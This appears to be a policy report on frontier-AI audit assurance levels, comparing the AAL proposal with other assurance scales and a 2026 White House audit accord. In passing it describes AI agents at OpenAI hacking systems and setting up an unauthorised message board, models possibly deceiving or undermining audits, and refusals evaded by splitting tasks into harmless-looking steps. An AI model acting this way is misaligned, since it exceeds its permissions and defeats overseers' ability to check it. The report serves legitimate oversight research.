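Brundage and co-authors call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

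An AI developer might claim that it has never trained a large model without a safety review. At AAL-1, the auditor asks for a written statement and largely accepts it. At AAL-2, the auditor compares a sample of computing records with safety review records and interviews the people who approved the reviews, but could miss a training run that nobody recorded. At AAL-3, the auditor follows all major training runs as they happen and tries to account for the company's entire computing capacity. At AAL-4, the auditor no longer has to trust the company's records, because the hardware reports how the company uses it and separate teams make unannounced visits.

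Accounting for computing capacity has to be nearly complete to be useful. If a company had 100,000 chips and could explain 97% of their use over a year, the unexplained 3% would equal 36,000 chips running for a month, which could be enough to train a substantial model in secret.

In this example the claim stays the same and the check gets deeper, as it should on an assurance scale. But higher AALs also widen the audit. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and the decisions around it, whereas an AAL-3 audit covers all of the company's activities unless there is a reason to exclude some. Because readers need to know both the level and the scope, the proposal would have every audit report state them, along with any exclusions and the reasons for them. A high level also does not mean that the result was good, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very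 poor.

The proposal leaves open who should choose the level. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those whose systems were within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. Governments could also require a particular level before buying AI for health or defence.

### Why audit the company and not one model

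The main argument for auditing whole companies is that a correct finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage et al. call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. They might find that a public chatbot is well controlled but miss that the company's researchers use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards.

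In configuration drift, the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The developer might connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some requests to another model. Such a change could affect the CV-screening firm's rankings even if the developer announced every new model version.

Non-compositional safety means that safe components can make an unsafe whole. A model might refuse an openly harmful request in a chat but complete the same task when an automated process splits it into innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying capabilities.

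The fourth error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

To avoid these errors, a lead auditor would combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Evidence about governance also helps the auditor decide how much to trust the other evidence. For instance, a safety document deserves less weight if its writer's bonus depended on an early release.

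The argument against treating one model test as a verdict on a company is convincing, but many customers need a narrower question answered. The CV-screening firm wants to know how the version it rents treats career gaps, and an audit of the developer would probably not test that. The audit could still help indirectly, because AAL-2 auditors verify that the model they examined is the one in service, which would make the developer's test results more relevant to the firm. No standard method yet exists for combining findings about models, chips and management into one judgement about a company, so two auditors could also reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

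### Early pilots and what has happened since

According to the proposal, one of the first AAL-1 audits was when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outside reviewers had also examined OpenAI's safety work for the release of gpt-oss, a model with public weights. These reviews took place before the levels existed, so nobody had planned them to meet AAL-1. They show that companies will sometimes give outsiders non-public information, but not whether two auditors would interpret the level in the same way.

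There appears to be no published audit at AAL-2 or above, although the proposal estimated that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. Brundage launched a nonprofit institute, AVERI, in January to promote such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute's role as mainly preparing the way for auditors, though it also plans pilot audits. No pilot results seem to be public yet.

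The most informative case since then is an investigation of the "Hugging Face incident", a hack involving a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI. METR published a report on the incident in August 2026. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up without permission. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning.

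METR's investigation went beyond what the lowest assurance level requires in some respects, because METR worked directly from a large body of internal records. But METR was investigating one known incident, so it knew where to look. An auditor who has to rule out incidents that nobody has noticed has a harder task and more records to examine.

Much of the technology for the two highest levels is still in development. At the time of the proposal, researchers had tested a way for a company and an evaluator to run tests without showing each other their secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or computing infrastructure. One topic was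 zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about the model. These proofs still take too much computation for routine use on the largest models.

### Objections to the AI Assurance Levels

The cost estimates may be too low. METR's team used about $400,000 of API credits to have AI read the records of the Hugging Face incident. That amount, which excludes the investigators' pay, is already within the estimated range for a complete AAL-1 audit. An AAL-3 auditor would have to monitor all of a company's models for years, so the estimate of "several million dollars" a year looks too low unless AI analysis becomes much cheaper. A leading AI company could afford far more, but a small company that only just qualifies as a frontier AI developer might struggle to pay for even the lowest level.

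Using AI to do the reading also adds a source of error. METR called its own AI agents "often unreliable", and Hall and Thompson ask how the team could know whether these agents described the others accurately. Investigators can check a sample of the answers by hand, but this only limits the error rate and can miss a rare, important mistake.

Companies worry that auditors will leak valuable secrets, and giving more people access to model weights creates more opportunities for theft. Auditors, in turn, depend on the company's cooperation. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its AI tools could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the final visit. OpenAI evidently agreed, but it still controlled how fast its investigators could work. Under the proposal, auditors should draw negative conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason,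 though this would discourage obvious refusals more than slow replies.

Under the proposal, someone other than the audited company must fund an AAL-3 audit, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company at any assurance level. In finance, regulators often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only six frontier companies, each paying the same, would receive about 17% of its fees from each and exceed both limits. Specialist auditors would need other kinds of clients or a more generous limit. The Decoder reports that AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. It would be sensible for AVERI to disclose these donations if it ran a pilot at one of those companies, even though the companies did not make them and AVERI is not primarily an auditor.

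The most serious objection, which Brundage and co-authors acknowledge, is that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria exists for frontier AI. Until one does, auditors will often have to measure a company against its own policies. A company with vague policies could then pass at AAL-4, while one with strict policies could fail at AAL-1. Giving auditors better access would not fix this weakness, which ISO/IEC 42001 shares when organisations choose their own pass marks.

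Auditors may also fall behind the technology. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Under the proposal, an audit result should lapse or drop to a lower level after a significant change, but there is no consensus on what counts as significant. Models may also behave differently under test. In January 2026, Brundage and co-authors thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. That minimum has now passed, and the methods for ruling out such deception are still among the least developed.

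### CEDAR-42001: grading what an audit has found

CEDAR-42001, which Surve and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit. It is meant for AI that controls physical equipment, such as vehicles, robots and industrial machinery, so it would not suit the CV-screening firm.

The method has two stages. In stage A, an assessor records the evidence for each of the 159 audit questions, and 26 rules in a fixed order turn each record into a finding, such as conformity or a minor nonconformity. Stage B leaves that finding unchanged and adds four things:

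- the part of the system or organisation that the practice concerns, such as sensing, decision-making or human supervision
- a maturity level, from "initial" to "optimized"
- a target level, which is higher for practices whose failure could do more harm
- a recommended action

A practice's maturity level depends on five scores from 0 to 4, which reflect how well the records support the practice, whether people carry it out consistently, whether anyone monitors it, whether it improves, and how well it connects with other parts of the system. A high score in one area cannot make up for a low score in another. To reach the fourth level, "managed", a practice needs sufficient scores for monitoring and improvement. An unresolved nonconformity limits the level it can reach.

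Suppose a robotaxi company has a procedure for remote staff to stop a vehicle. Staff know and follow the procedure, but nobody measures how long they take. An auditor may still find that the company conforms to the standard. Under CEDAR-42001, the lack of monitoring keeps the practice below "managed". If the company is aiming for that level, it would learn that it has to start measuring response times, which is more useful than learning only that it has passed.

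Surve and colleagues call the result an "assurance posture", but the levels mostly grade the company's practices. An assessor could assign "optimized" after reading a few documents, or "initial" after months of investigation. In this report's terms, CEDAR-42001 adds a maturity scale to an audit without making the audit deeper. Its results can show where to look more closely, such as at the vehicle's controller, but not whether an attacker could defeat that controller.

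The rules always give the same output for the same scores, but two assessors may score the same evidence differently and so reach different results. Surve and colleagues tried the method only on their invented fleet operator and, retrospectively, on the Cruise accident. A trial in which several auditors independently scored a real company would be a much stronger test.

### OWASP's three verification levels

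OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has an Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard with three levels. Level 1 contains basic requirements for all AI applications. Level 2 adds requirements for systems that handle sensitive data or important decisions, and level 3 adds more for systems that must withstand capable attackers. Each organisation using the standard chooses the level that fits its risks.

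A higher verification level mainly means that the application has to meet more requirements. It does not show how thoroughly anyone checked them, so a buyer should also ask who did the checking and how.

The standard is more concrete than ISO/IEC 42001 and could supply some of the criteria that auditors lack, but it covers security and not fairness to applicants.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

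Financial auditors use a simpler scale with two grades of assurance. Either grade can apply to the same statement, and the wording of the auditor's conclusion depends on the evidence behind it.

Suppose the CV-screening firm publishes a statement that it repeated its career-gap test after each of the last four model changes. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the staff responsible and check that the records look plausible. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would gather much more evidence, perhaps by comparing the test dates with the developer's notices and rerunning some of the tests. The auditor then words the conclusion positively, stating that in their opinion the statement is correct in all material respects.

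Annual audits of listed companies' accounts give reasonable assurance, usually because the law requires it. An organisation that wants assurance on something else can often choose the level, and limited assurance is cheaper.

The AALs partly follow this vocabulary. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance". In the proposal's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, which has the typical negative form, the auditors report that they found no evidence during a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Under some professional standards, such a short engagement would not count as an audit. The other AALs do not correspond neatly to "reasonable assurance", a term that would be hard to apply to AI until auditors agree on how much evidence is enough.

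Accounting's two grades of assurance are easier to remember than the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, and accountants have had decades to work out what each grade requires. But an audit doesn't guarantee the absence of fraud, though people often believe it does. The collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed that audited accounts can be badly wrong. An AI company's customers could also read too much into the word "audited" if they saw it without the grade.

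### Scales that grade danger or safeguards

Some well-known scales resemble assurance levels but measure something else. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some uses, and places detailed obligations on high-risk ones and much lighter ones on most others. The CV-screening system is high-risk before anyone has tested it, and excellent test results would not move it to a lower class.

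Safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, are targets for how reliable a safety function has to be. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1. The limit is ten times stricter at each successive level, reaching one per 100 million hours at level 4. Demonstrating level 4 by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule, so assessors have to rely heavily on evidence about the design. The standard also requires more rigorous development and more independent assessment at higher levels, so the scale affects assurance as well.

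Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, set out the safeguards a model needs as its capabilities become more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model required them. The level indicated which protections Anthropic intended to have in place, and an AAL would add information about how thoroughly an outsider had checked them.

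The abbreviations are likely to cause confusion. "AAL" also stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a grade for login security, and "AI Assurance Level" had already been used with another meaning before January 2026.

The two kinds of scale work well together if a model's danger level determines how thoroughly it must be audited. A regulator could, for example, accept AAL-1 for models with modest capabilities and require AAL-3 for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Both ratings would still be needed, since a very dangerous model may have had only a superficial audit.

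### The audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the four-point accord emphasises independent audits and "robust internal controls". It is voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

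The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check how safe its models are, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
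| 31 January 2027 | Adopt at least basic standards of its own for these controls, and try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December but have no deadline for finishing an audit. Neither Stan nor the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post, mentions any audit criteria, required access, assurance level or duty to publish the results. Neither explains what would disqualify an auditor for lack of independence.

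The controls give some indication of what the audits would cover. They are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and prevent models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. This would include incidents like the one METR investigated. The scope is narrower than the four kinds of risk in the AAL proposal, although the auditors' work could extend beyond these controls.

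The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has written its own minimum standards for the auditor to check. If it hires the auditor on the last permitted day, the board committee is due to meet 31 days later. That may be enough time for a short AAL-1 audit, but an AAL-2 audit takes months. The committee may therefore have to review compliance at its first meeting with little or no evidence from the auditor.

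On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and finds OpenAI's claim about the accord plausible. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. The degree of access matters for the level of assurance because the AAL proposal treats embedded auditors with at least an ordinary employee's access as one way to achieve the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires.
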